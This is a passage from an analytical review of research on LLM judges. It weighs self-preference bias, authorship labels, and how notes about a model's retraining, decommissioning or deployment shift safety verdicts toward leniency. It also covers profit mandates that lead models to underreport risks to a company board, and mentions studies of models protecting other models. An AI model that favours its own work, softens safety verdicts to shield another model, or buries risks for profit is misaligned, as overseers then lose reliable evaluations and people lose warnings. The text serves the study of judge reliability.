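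Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer. Then they replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and measure again. A judge that can't recognise the better answer will do equally badly both times, so only a difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference. The table gives some of their results.

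| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

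Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own worse answers about half the time, but it voted for other models' worse answers about as often, as a guessing judge would. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. In a rerun of the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's inferior one.

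The control also reverses the effect of model size. The Qwen results on following instructions use data that Chen and colleagues released. In their analysis, the smallest models looked the most biased. After the control, the smallest model shows no bias and the larger ones show some.

Deflationists would expect most of the effect to disappear under this control. Functionalists can point to what remains in the larger models, which are presumably better at recognising their own answers. The remainder could also arise without a motive, if a judge believes its own wrong answer but not another model's different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise. Belief in the answer therefore probably doesn't explain all of the remainder, but the judge's familiarity with the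 way the answer is argued still could.

They also asked judges to reason before voting. This didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and in Qwen models it seemed to increase it. In contrast, Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning reduced Qwen judges' bias toward long answers. If thinking harder worsens directional biases, as Kunda suspected, self-preference is a better candidate for motivated bias than the preference for long answers. But the two studies used different generations of Qwen, so this is only a hint.

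### Judging work that has no style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge work that contained none of their own wording, so the judges could not recognise or prefer their own phrasing. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence constraints on a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times, but nobody wrote the stories. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

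Because every selection used the same sentences, no model's writing style could affect the scores. The models still differed recognisably in what they selected. A simple statistical classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The judges first scored the selections without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others'. Chae and colleagues then controlled for how good each model's selections were and how severe each judge was. The estimated self-preference was 0.181 points across all ten judges, and 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

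Those two judges had given at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to just two adjacent scores. Leaving them out makes sense, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same mark will appear to favour its own selections if the other judges rate those selections poorly. This is another form of the guessing problem. The average of 0.003 may also hide differences between judges. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary between them, the average was not significantly different from zero, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may have favoured their own selections while others undervalued theirs.

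Both readings can explain why self-preference disappeared under blind judging. If it normally comes from familiar wording, that wording was absent, and if it comes from a motive, the judge had no obvious way to tell which selections to favour. The result is harder to reconcile with the broader idea that judges favour anything familiar, since a model's own selections ought to be familiar even without its wording.

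### "Your own selection"

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added authorship labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then scored every selection twice more, once with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and once with a prompt attributing it to "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The researchers repeated each of these gradings three times.

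The self-label raised all four scores, by 0.29 to 0.57 points and by 0.43 on average. Its effect was as large when the label was false as when it was true. True authorship made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. But that figure mostly confirms that the matching worked, because Chae and colleagues had paired selections that the judge already rated alike. The evidence that true authorship doesn't matter comes from the blind experiment.

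All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other label, but they differed in which scores changed from the blind condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores for selections labelled as its own by 0.30 and lowered the others by 0.34, and five more judges also moved in both directions. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised selections labelled as their own without reliably changing the others. GPT-5.5 lowered the others by 0.34 and did not raise selections labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for all labelled selections, but more so for those labelled as other models' work.

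Chae and colleagues then repeated the experiment with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 of them, and a model that wasn't among the judges rewrote them all in a common style. On a 10-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness, and it lowered feasibility by 0.12.

These experiments are closer to the trivia game than the earlier ones are. The content stays the same while something that might matter to the judge changes, and the scores change with it. Functionalists would predict this result if judges had a motive to favour their own work. A deflationist who thought self-preference was only about familiar wording would have predicted no change. A deflationist who also counts the label as a feature can explain the result, though the explanation would be more impressive if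 they had listed that feature in advance.

The fall in feasibility scores doesn't fit a simple wish for the proposal to do well, because such a wish should raise every score. A functionalist could reply that the judge, like the trivia players, is limited by what it can justify. Perhaps it gives a low feasibility score because a higher one would be hard to justify, but still raises the overall score. A simpler explanation is that novel proposals are usually harder to carry out, so anything that makes a proposal seem newer will also make it seem less feasible.

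### Model names on medical answers

A study published a month before this writing appears to find almost the reverse.

 

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own author with its average rank from the other seven judges. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its author ranked it third, the author's self-preference was one place.

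All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, as did correcting for the order of the answers. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the model's name shown on each answer, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

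Blind self-preference persisted after the controls in this study but disappeared in the story experiment. Labels slightly weakened self-preference in this study and had a clear effect in the story experiment. The two designs differ enough to explain both differences in results.

The medical answers were full texts, with a style, a length, a choice of evidence and a view about treatment, while the story selections were only choices from a fixed list. The medical study also uses the other judges' opinions as its standard of comparison, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. A teacher who values brevity writes short essays and gives short essays high marks, so she will rate her own essay higher than her colleagues do, even if she has forgotten that she wrote it. A model that writes and grades by the same idea of a good medical answer would show the same pattern. Deflationists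 would predict this, and a motive isn't needed to explain it.

The labels also differed. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, whereas Ansari and colleagues showed names such as "Claude Opus 5" and don't report telling any judge which name was its own. The label gave a judge no new self-interested reason to favour the work unless the judge connected the name with itself. If it did make that connection, functionalists who attribute a motive to the judge should have expected the bias to grow, but the bias didn't grow.

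Model names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. If the eight medical judges shared an opinion about which models are good, showing the names would have brought their rankings closer together, and that alone would shrink the gap between an answer's author and the other judges. The small fall in that gap is therefore weak evidence about motives either way.

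### What else the label could do

The phrase "your own selection" avoids the problem of reputation, but it still gives the judge information. The prompt said that the judge had earlier picked these constraints as the most useful for a story, so the judge had some reason to think the result met its standards. The roles in the trivia game carried no such information.

The label might also trigger an association learned from human writing. People often present their own work favourably and review other people's work more critically. A language model trained on such text could learn that high marks and warm comments tend to follow phrases like "your own", without having anything that works like a wish for the selection to do well. This would explain why false labels had as much effect as true ones. It might also explain the results for research proposals, since people often call their own idea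 new and exciting while admitting that it will be hard to carry out.

Part of the effect may come from the labels rather than from the judge. According to Chae and colleagues, Marioriyad and colleagues found in 2025 that judges favour work labelled as an expert's over work labelled as a human's, and both over work labelled as a language model's. The phrase "another language model" could therefore lower a score because of the words "language model", which would explain why GPT-5.5 marked down the work of others without raising scores for its own.

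Further labels could separate these explanations. If "another language model" lowers scores because judges think poorly of language models, "another expert" should not lower them. To test the learned association, researchers could use a setting where authors are usually modest, such as an apologetic letter accompanying a first draft, and attach the same letter to work labelled as someone else's. The self-label should then help less, or even hurt, if the association explains the effect, but it should still help if judges have a motive to favour their own work.

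### Does the preference find another route?

Attempts to correct self-preference roughly test whether judges reach a favoured conclusion in different ways, because each correction removes one thing a judge might rely on.

Mahbub and Feng gave five models multiple-choice questions about long passages and had each model explain its answer. The models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When the wrong answer was the judge's own, judges that recognised it as theirs were more likely to vote for it, with a correlation of 0.63. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms, judges recognised their answers less often and were less likely to vote for them when they were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, and people who compared the original and edited versions rated them as equal in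 quality.

If small stylistic cues support the bias, removing all stylistic differences should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge then recognised its own answer more often and showed a stronger preference for it when it was wrong. They conclude that once the answers no longer differed in style, the judge relied on which one it agreed with.

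Two ordinary habits together could produce something similar to this result, even though it looks like the judge finding another way to favour its own work. Suppose familiar style adds 0.3 to the judge's score for its own answer and agreement with the answer adds 0.4. On the logistic scale used for reward models, the judge would pick its own answer 67% of the time. Without the difference in style, it would do so 60% of the time. The preference survives because agreement was already adding to the score, so the judge doesn't need a goal that makes it switch from one habit to the other.

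However, the preference grew after the paraphrasing, and adding up fixed habits doesn't predict that. Functionalists could say that the judge relied more on agreement once style no longer helped its answer. But the growth can also be explained without motivation. The judge may sometimes have preferred the rival's style, so that when paraphrasing removed it, the judge's mistaken belief decided more of the cases. A paraphrase also changes far more than two words, so it could lose something that made the rival's answer convincing.

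In another repair, which had a different result, Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. Some bias remained but it did not rebound, which is roughly what fixed habits predict. A flexible motive should have compensated here too, unless the rewriting also hid which answer was the judge's own.

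Mahbub and Feng also tested whether judges favour their own writing style over agreement with their own answer. They paired the judge's chosen answer with an explanation written by its rival, and the rival's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger models moved toward the correct answer when they had written the explanation for it. A judge that wanted to have been right should have stuck with its original choice. Familiarity and a motive to favour one's own writing both predict this shift, but the goal of such a motive would have to be about the text rather than about being right.

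To show flexibility, researchers would have to measure how much weight a judge gives each cue before and after they remove another. If the weight on agreement rose only when agreement helped the judge's own answer, two fixed habits would be a poor explanation. Researchers would also need the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. With that control, two of the three judges tested on this reading task showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers.

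### Criteria that a program can check

A vague standard such as "overall quality" makes it easy for a judge to favour one answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by asking twelve judges yes-or-no questions that a program could also answer. The judges checked whether a text followed instructions such as using no commas in one set, and decided whether code would pass a particular test in the other. Among answers that had actually failed, the researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

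If self-preference came only from vague standards, this should have removed it. It nearly did for the simple instructions. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so, and the larger of those was 1.30. But on the programming tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

GPT-5 had that ratio even though it was the most accurate judge, agreeing with the true result 97% of the time. An accurate judge can have a high ratio because it rarely passes other models' failures. If it wrongly passes 1% of theirs and 20% of its own, its ratio is 20. GPT-5's own failures may also be harder for it to spot, because if it misreads a problem when writing a program, it may well misread it the same way when judging the program. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the judge's quality,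 but the ratio doesn't match one model's failures with equally difficult failures by others. Shared mistakes could therefore explain much of the ratio without a motive.

They also used a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, where the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so Llama was stricter with its own failures than with other models'. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Functionalists would expect this if a judge favours its own work only as far as it can justify doing so. Deflationists would expect it too, because any habit has more influence when the evidence is unclear.

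Some of the medical criteria describe faults, and an answer loses points for meeting them. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on these than on criteria that describe merits. To favour its own answer on a fault criterion, a judge has to say that the criterion is not met, so the bias can't be just a habit of saying "yes" to familiar text. The bias helps the judge's own answer in both cases, as a motive would. But the judges couldn't see how many points each criterion added or took away, and could tell only from its content that it described a fault. A general impression that familiar answers are good would also lead them to overlook faults.

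## Evidence from stakes and stated objectives

Under Kunda's definition, which *Of Headlamps and Marbles* shares, a motive concerns the outcome of the reasoning. The most direct test for a motive is therefore to change what depends on the verdict while keeping the evidence the same. For example, researchers can tell a judge that a low score will get an answer's author retrained, which doesn't change the quality of the answer. An authorship label gives the judge information about the work it is grading, but a statement about the verdict's consequences need not.

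*Reasoning about climate change* points out that researchers must account for people's prior beliefs before inferring a political motive. This test also avoids much of that problem, because a model that grades the same answer twice starts from the same beliefs both times, unless the sentence about consequences changes them.

The test isn't perfect, because consequences can also affect how much proof a judge should require. A judge with no wish to help the model might still require more proof before giving a verdict that would shut it down permanently.

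### Telling a judge what will happen to the model

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran this test on three judges with a fixed set of 1,520 answers. The answers included clearly safe ones, refusals, openly harmful ones and subtly harmful ones. One of the subtly harmful answers explained which household chemicals release toxic vapour when mixed but left out the safety advice. The questions came from two sets of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a set of general questions, MT-Bench.

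Three judges each labelled the answers "safe" or "unsafe" under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In one condition, the judge was told nothing about consequences. In the others, it was told that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently decommissioned, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

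Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of each note by the verdict shift,

ΔV = (100/N) Σ (vᵢ − bᵢ).

Here N is the number of answers, bᵢ is the judge's verdict on answer i without the note (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and vᵢ is its verdict with the note. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B flagged 58 of the 150 subtly harmful HarmBench answers without a note and 49 when the note mentioned retraining, so the shift was −6.0 percentage points. This is a net figure, so it would be the same if 20 verdicts had changed to "safe" and 11 to "unsafe".

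On the two safety sets, Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −3.0 points for retraining, −2.6 for decommissioning and −3.0 for deployment. Their full results for the same answers average to smaller shifts of about −2.2, −1.3 and −1.2. The shifts were usually largest for the subtly harmful answers, where the correct verdict is least obvious. The largest shift on the safety sets came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers without a note and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. Because this is the most extreme of many comparisons, a repeat would probably find a smaller effect.

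### Which motive would explain the leniency?

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment note to make judges stricter, presumably because a mistake would then reach millions of users. They found leniency instead, which they call a paradox. Whether it is one depends on the motive attributed to the judge. If the judge wants the assessed model to do well, it should be lenient here too, because high scores get the model deployed. The table compares this motive with two other explanations.

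| What drives the verdict | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the model to do well | more lenient | much more lenient | more lenient |
| Wanting to protect the public | stricter | stricter | stricter |
| Reacting to official-sounding wording | some shift | similar shift | similar shift |
| Reported average shift | −3.0 | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The averages are evidence against a motive to protect the public. A motive to help the model would explain their direction but not their relative sizes. Permanent removal is worse for a model than retraining, so a judge with this motive should have reacted most to the decommissioning note, as Gupta and colleagues predicted. The retraining note also does not sound much like a threat, because it described the retraining as a way to improve the model's alignment and capabilities. A judge that reacted the same way to anything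 that sounded like an official assessment would produce roughly these averages. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that mentioning consequences triggers a trained habit of avoiding conflict, whatever the consequences are.

The separate results are less consistent than the averages. With the deployment note, DeepSeek-R1 became much more lenient toward subtly harmful HarmBench answers, but it became slightly stricter with all four kinds of WildGuard answers. Qwen2.5-72B was more lenient on HarmBench under every note, and on WildGuard it was slightly stricter on average when the note mentioned decommissioning or deployment. A wish for the model to do well shouldn't depend on which set of safety questions the judge is reading. (DeepSeek-R1's WildGuard results also cover only 129 to 140 of the 150 answers in each condition with a note, so missing verdicts may explain some of its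 small shifts.)

The MT-Bench results are even harder to explain by a wish to help the assessed model. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of the refusals unsafe without a note, 63.8% when the note mentioned retraining, and 66.3% when it mentioned decommissioning. Those verdicts would hurt the assessed model, yet DeepSeek-V3 also became more lenient toward flawed answers to the same questions. It may have treated refusing to answer an ordinary question as a worse fault in a serious assessment, but neither a general wish to help nor general leniency predicts both changes.

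Qwen2.5-72B had also written the clearly safe answers, so it was sometimes judging its own work. On HarmBench, each note lowered its flag rate for these answers by 2.7 points, compared with 4.0 to 6.0 points for the subtly harmful answers, which Llama had written. The smaller drop doesn't suggest that Qwen was protecting itself in particular. But nobody told it which answers were its own. It had also flagged only 10% of them to begin with, which left less room for the rate to fall.

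### How strong the evidence is

Gupta and colleagues divide the results from the safety sets into 72 combinations of judge, note, question set and kind of answer. They count 58 as lenient, but this includes combinations in which nothing changed. In their full results, the share of answers flagged fell in 46 combinations, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. In six of those 10, Qwen2.5-72B was judging refusals. It had flagged none of them without a note, so it couldn't have become more lenient.

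Even without the unchanged results, 46 against 16 is far from an even split. But the combinations aren't independent, because the study compares all three notes with the same baseline verdicts. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in the baseline run, it would seem more lenient under every note. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a setting that makes its verdicts vary from run to run. Running the baseline several times would show how much of the shift is noise.

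The judges are also fairly old open-weight models, and newer ones may behave differently. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that several newer models act to protect another model without being given that goal. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found a similar tendency to protect a human employee facing dismissal, so if these models have a protective motive, it may have little to do with loyalty to other AI systems.

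The most important gap in the study by Gupta and colleagues is the lack of a control note that mentions no consequences. The baseline system prompt had no note and described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. Each note began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and a sentence saying that the evaluation was part of a safety monitoring programme, was a critical safety audit, or would determine expanded deployment. The note then described what would happen to the model. Comparing the notes with the baseline therefore can't separate the effect of the consequence from the effect of the introduction.

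Other experiments suggest that introductions like these can affect models' judgements. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models judged whether to start a war in 32 scenarios, ten times with a short cue that they were being evaluated and ten times without. The cue changed their answers and which facts in the scenario influenced them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked for impartial judgement in different words. Switching prompts reversed GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict on two of ten questions and GPT-4.1-mini's on three.

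But an imposing tone doesn't always change a grade. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), three models marked computer-science exams, and telling them that they were harsh teaching assistants changed their average error by less than two points. Two strict rules, one of which forbade partial credit for work that didn't run correctly, raised the error to between 20 and 26 points. So these graders responded much more to what they were told to do than to being called harsh. Nobody has ruled out that the words "critical safety audit" explain the leniency, but that isn't a reason to assume they do.

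### A mandate to maximise profit

Researchers can also give a model an objective, rather than tell it what would follow from its verdict, and see whether its judgements shift to suit that objective. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) did this with eight models. Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. It reviewed one document about a possible risk, rated the risk and decided whether to report it. This is close to what a safety judge does, though the models weren't graders in the strict sense, because they assessed documents rather than the outputs of other models.

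In each of the three documents, a company expert gave a reassuring interpretation of ambiguous evidence. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the count was still below the threshold for telling the board. In some trials, the prompt added that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. It also included warnings against both reporting routine matters and missing important risks, and it contained no instruction to play down a risk. Each model read each document 50 times under each of three prompts, for a total of 3,600 trials.

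The profit mandate increased the share of permissive judgements, which accept the expert's reassurance without flagging the problem, by 6.8 percentage points. The models recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4% without the mandate. They also rated the risks as less severe, sometimes choosing the lowest severity rating, which they almost never did without the mandate. A second version of the mandate, which listed the costs of both kinds of mistake, increased permissive judgements by 5.4 points.

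The mandate also increased permissive judgements in every industry tested outside manufacturing (healthcare, hospitality, investment management, telecoms and advice on mergers), by 12.0 points overall. Functionalists can argue that this is what we should expect from a motive, since a grader that favours whatever seems profitable would do so for a hospital as readily as for a factory. A deflationist can reply that the prompt contained the word "profitability" each time, and that the word may be associated with relaxed attitudes to risk in business writing generally.

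### Did the mandate change the models' beliefs?

A company's AI assistant might estimate a risk correctly but still report it less often if its objective is to maximise profit, because reporting has costs. The objective would then raise its threshold for acting without changing its belief, so this wouldn't be much like motivated reasoning.

The severity ratings are therefore more relevant to motivated reasoning than the recommendations to the board. As So argues, if the mandate had changed only the threshold, the ratings should have stayed the same. But the form didn't define "severity" as either danger to people or effect on the business, and a model told to care about profit could reasonably take it to mean the second. This is partly why So treats the recommendations, whose meaning is clearer, as the main result. That makes sense for a study of what directors get to hear, but the recommendations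 are less useful for our question because they are the result that a change of threshold could most easily explain.

A simple improvement would be to ask the assistant for the probability that someone will be injured within a year, since profit gives it no reason to change that number.

The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. They acknowledged the risk in over 99% of trials, with or without the mandate, so they hadn't overlooked it. Their use of financial arguments did change. Without the mandate, 56.0% of the reasoning texts used profitability to argue for reporting the problem, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With the mandate, this share fell to 46.1%, and the share that used profitability to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. This looks like the selective use of arguments that Kunda describes. But the argument that an investigation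 now would cost less than a lawsuit later was still available and served the profit goal just as well, so it isn't obvious why models that wanted profit above all would have used it less.

The mandate may have changed the question the models started from. Kunda allowed that a motive in people may only suggest a slanted question, and language models are sensitive to slanted questions even when nothing depends on the answer. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models answered inconsistently about the same facts when a question presupposed a different answer. A model with a profit mandate may start from "Is there a good reason not to bother the board?" and then reason as usual.

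### Safety objectives and sound judgement

If the direction of an objective matters, telling models to put safety first should not make them more permissive. In a separate study of 3,240 trials with four models, So removed the warnings about reporting too much or too little and varied only the objective. The profit objective still increased permissive judgements by 8.3 points, while the safety objective changed them by 0.6 points, well within chance. He takes this as evidence that the models were not merely following instructions, because a safety instruction should then have changed their judgements too.

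A model that only followed instructions could show the same asymmetry. The company policies in the prompt already required the models to report safety trends that might lead to a serious accident. Telling them that safety comes first therefore adds little, whereas telling them to maximise profit adds a consideration against reporting.

A floor effect may also have contributed to the result. If the models were already cautious about most documents, a safety objective could not make them much more so. This can't fully explain the result, because in the main study the models accepted the expert's reassurance about one document, which concerned a chemical's warning label, in most trials even without a mandate. A safety objective could have made them much stricter on that document, but the pooled figure of 0.6 doesn't show whether it did.

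The study's other objectives raise a bigger problem for the idea that the models were pursuing profit. An objective to use sound business judgement increased permissive judgements by 7.2 points, almost as much as the profit objective did. "Reasonable diligence" increased them by 6.1, though this could be chance. Although So groups both with the profit-serving objectives, asking someone to be reasonably diligent is closer to giving them an accuracy goal. A person given that instruction would probably read the accident figures more carefully. The business language in these objectives seems likely to have contributed to the increases, perhaps by making the models readier to defer to the company's own experts.

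### Models that resist the mandate

The profit mandate increased o4-mini's permissive judgements by 20.7 points and Grok 3 Mini's by more than 15, but it had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. All five models received the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain the effect. Something in how developers trained o4-mini must also have contributed.

This helps the functionalist a little. It is doubtful whether a goal given in the prompt is the model's own motive, but a tendency to let such goals influence its assessment of risk would belong to the trained model. However, a model's assessment could fail to shift for several reasons. The model may have separated what is true from what is profitable, or it may have concluded that reporting the problem was the profitable thing to do. In the second case, it would have the profit motive but show no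 bias.

In a small follow-up, the mandate's effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 at the highest reasoning setting. If this holds up in a larger sample, it is another case in which more reasoning reduces a directional error. It would suggest that the mandate is a shallow cue for o4-mini, which the model can disregard when it reasons longer.

Some studies give a model a side more openly. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one party. The summaries the models wrote as lawyers scored as more biased than those they wrote as judges. But the lawyer prompts told the models to present the arguments that supported their client and rebut the other side's, so the summaries are advocacy and weak evidence of what the models would have concluded for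 themselves. The profit mandate is a better test because it leaves the model to work out how the objective bears on an accident report.

### Repeating the human experiments on language models

Another approach is to give language models the same instructions that produce motivated reasoning in people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political science experiments with ten models. The original studies, published between 2013 and 2016, had 8,558 participants. People read about a policy, such as an energy law or drilling for oil, and said how strongly they supported it. In two of the studies, they also rated the arguments on each side.

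The experimenters had tried to create an accuracy goal in some people and a directional goal in others. In the energy law study, for example, they told some participants that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, and others that they would have to justify their party affiliation. The second instruction moved people toward their party's position, while the first left opinions about the same as with no instruction. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions and compared how support varied across conditions.

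Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the models matched people. Tau is 1 if the models' average answers put the conditions in the same order as people's did, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate for support, only three were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. On ratings of arguments, which are closer to grading, several models matched people moderately well in one study, but none did in the other. They conclude that models without an assigned personality don't reproduce human motivated reasoning.

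That conclusion seems right, but it is weak evidence against motives in graders. A reminder of party loyalty gives a person a directional goal because she already belongs to a party. A language model doesn't belong to one, so neither functionalists nor deflationists should expect the reminder to affect it as it affects her. Pate and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models with Democrats where the original studies reported results by party, because most models lean left. But a model can lean left without wanting to agree with the Democrats. In one of the studies, Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic profiles and still found no match with people.

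A low correlation can also arise for reasons unrelated to motives. The conditions differed in the goal, the strength of the arguments, and what people learned about the parties. A model could respond to the goal just as people do and still match them poorly because it responds differently to the arguments. A model that ignored the goal could also match people well by responding to the arguments as they do. Comparing each model's answers under the accuracy instruction with its own answers under the directional one would be more informative.

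Missing answers are another limitation. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered often enough in all four studies. In the study of the energy law, the instruction about motivation affected how often three of the other models gave an opinion, which the correlations can't capture.

### Separating a motive from a reaction to wording

In all three notes that Gupta and colleagues used, leniency helped the assessed model, because low scores led to something bad or high scores led to something good. A judge that wanted to help the model would therefore have become more lenient in every case, and so would a judge that became lenient whenever it read about consequences. To tell them apart, researchers need notes under which leniency would hurt the model.

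This takes four nearly identically worded sentences. Each says that models with consistently low or high scores will be either removed or kept in service.

| Added sentence | A judge that wants the model to survive | A judge that reacts to the word "removed" | A judge that reacts to any such note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to removal | more lenient | more lenient | more lenient |
| High scores lead to removal | stricter | more lenient | more lenient |
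| Low scores keep the model in service | stricter | no change | more lenient |
| High scores keep the model in service | more lenient | no change | more lenient |

If S₁ to S₄ are the verdict shifts for the four rows, the part that depends on the model's interest is

M = [(S₁ + S₄) − (S₂ + S₃)] / 4.

Suppose every note shifts the verdicts by −3 points. Then M is 0, and the judge is reacting to the notes in general. If the shifts are −5, −1, −1 and −5, the average is still −3, but M is −2. The notes make this judge more lenient overall, and it also favours whichever verdict keeps the model in service. M is also 0 for a judge that reacts only to the word "removed" or only to the word "low".

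A rule that removes models for high safety scores sounds odd, and a judge might infer that something is wrong with the assessment. To address this, researchers could state in the prompt that a coin toss decided which scores would lead to removal. They could also state that the consequence would fall on a model that had nothing to do with the answer. The rule would then carry no information about the answer, like the random roles in the trivia game, and would give a judge that cared only about public safety no reason to demand more or less proof. If the verdicts still matched the other model's interest, the researchers could ask for the probability that the answer is unsafe, to see whether the judge's estimate had changed or only its verdict.

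The experiment would still need a note that mentions no consequences, to find out what causes any general shift. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how often models refuse requests, has a useful pattern. It starts from the sentence about a helpful AI assistant that Gupta and colleagues used. One version adds that the responses are logged to improve the service, and another adds that a safety team reviews them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly gives its judges no note, a note saying that the text is a revision, or a note that also gives an earlier score. The stakes experiment would compare no note, a note announcing a safety audit, and a note announcing the audit and its consequences.

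A note that looks neutral may still influence a model's answers. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), an instruction to verify independently nearly doubled the extra effect of assertive wording on models' answers, from 20.5 to 40.2 points. Different phrasings of the same manipulation also gave effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. Each of the four sentences would therefore need several paraphrases, and the result would be convincing only if M had the same sign for most of the paraphrases.

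When a judge compares two answers, researchers can swap the answers' labels to reverse which one the judge has an interest in favouring. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swaps descriptions of who wrote each answer and leaves everything else unchanged. The labels could instead say that one author would be removed if it lost and that the other would stay in service either way. A judge that wanted to prevent removals would favour whichever answer had the removal label.

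Stakes could also apply to the model doing the work. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B received the same maths problems with a promise of reward either for expressing doubt when uncertain or for confident, concise answers. It hedged in about 13% to 17% of answers when promised a reward for caution, compared with 4% when promised one for confidence. This difference is small given only 24 runs per condition, and the promise also specified which style to use. A similar test of a judge would need to promise a reward that depends on the verdict without hinting at how to write it.

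Researchers could reverse the profit experiment in the same way, for example by adding that an insurer pays the company a large bonus for every risk that reaches the board. A model following the company's interest should then report more risks, including some that don't deserve reporting.

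## Evidence from the judge's reasons and internal states

The experiments on stakes and objectives mostly compare verdicts, so they reveal little about how a note about retraining leads a judge to a milder verdict. Motivated reasoning is partly a claim about that process. In people, a directional goal (wanting to reach a particular conclusion) works through reasons, since a person gives up the conclusion if she can't justify it. A reward model may favour long answers, but it writes no reasons, so this sign of a motive can't apply to it.

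An LLM judge often writes reasons for its verdict. These reasons may shape the verdict, in which case a weak argument for the biased verdict could stop the bias from affecting the result. Or the judge may have given the same verdict without them. Which of these is true depends partly on whether the judge writes its reasons or its verdict first.

### Score first or reasons first

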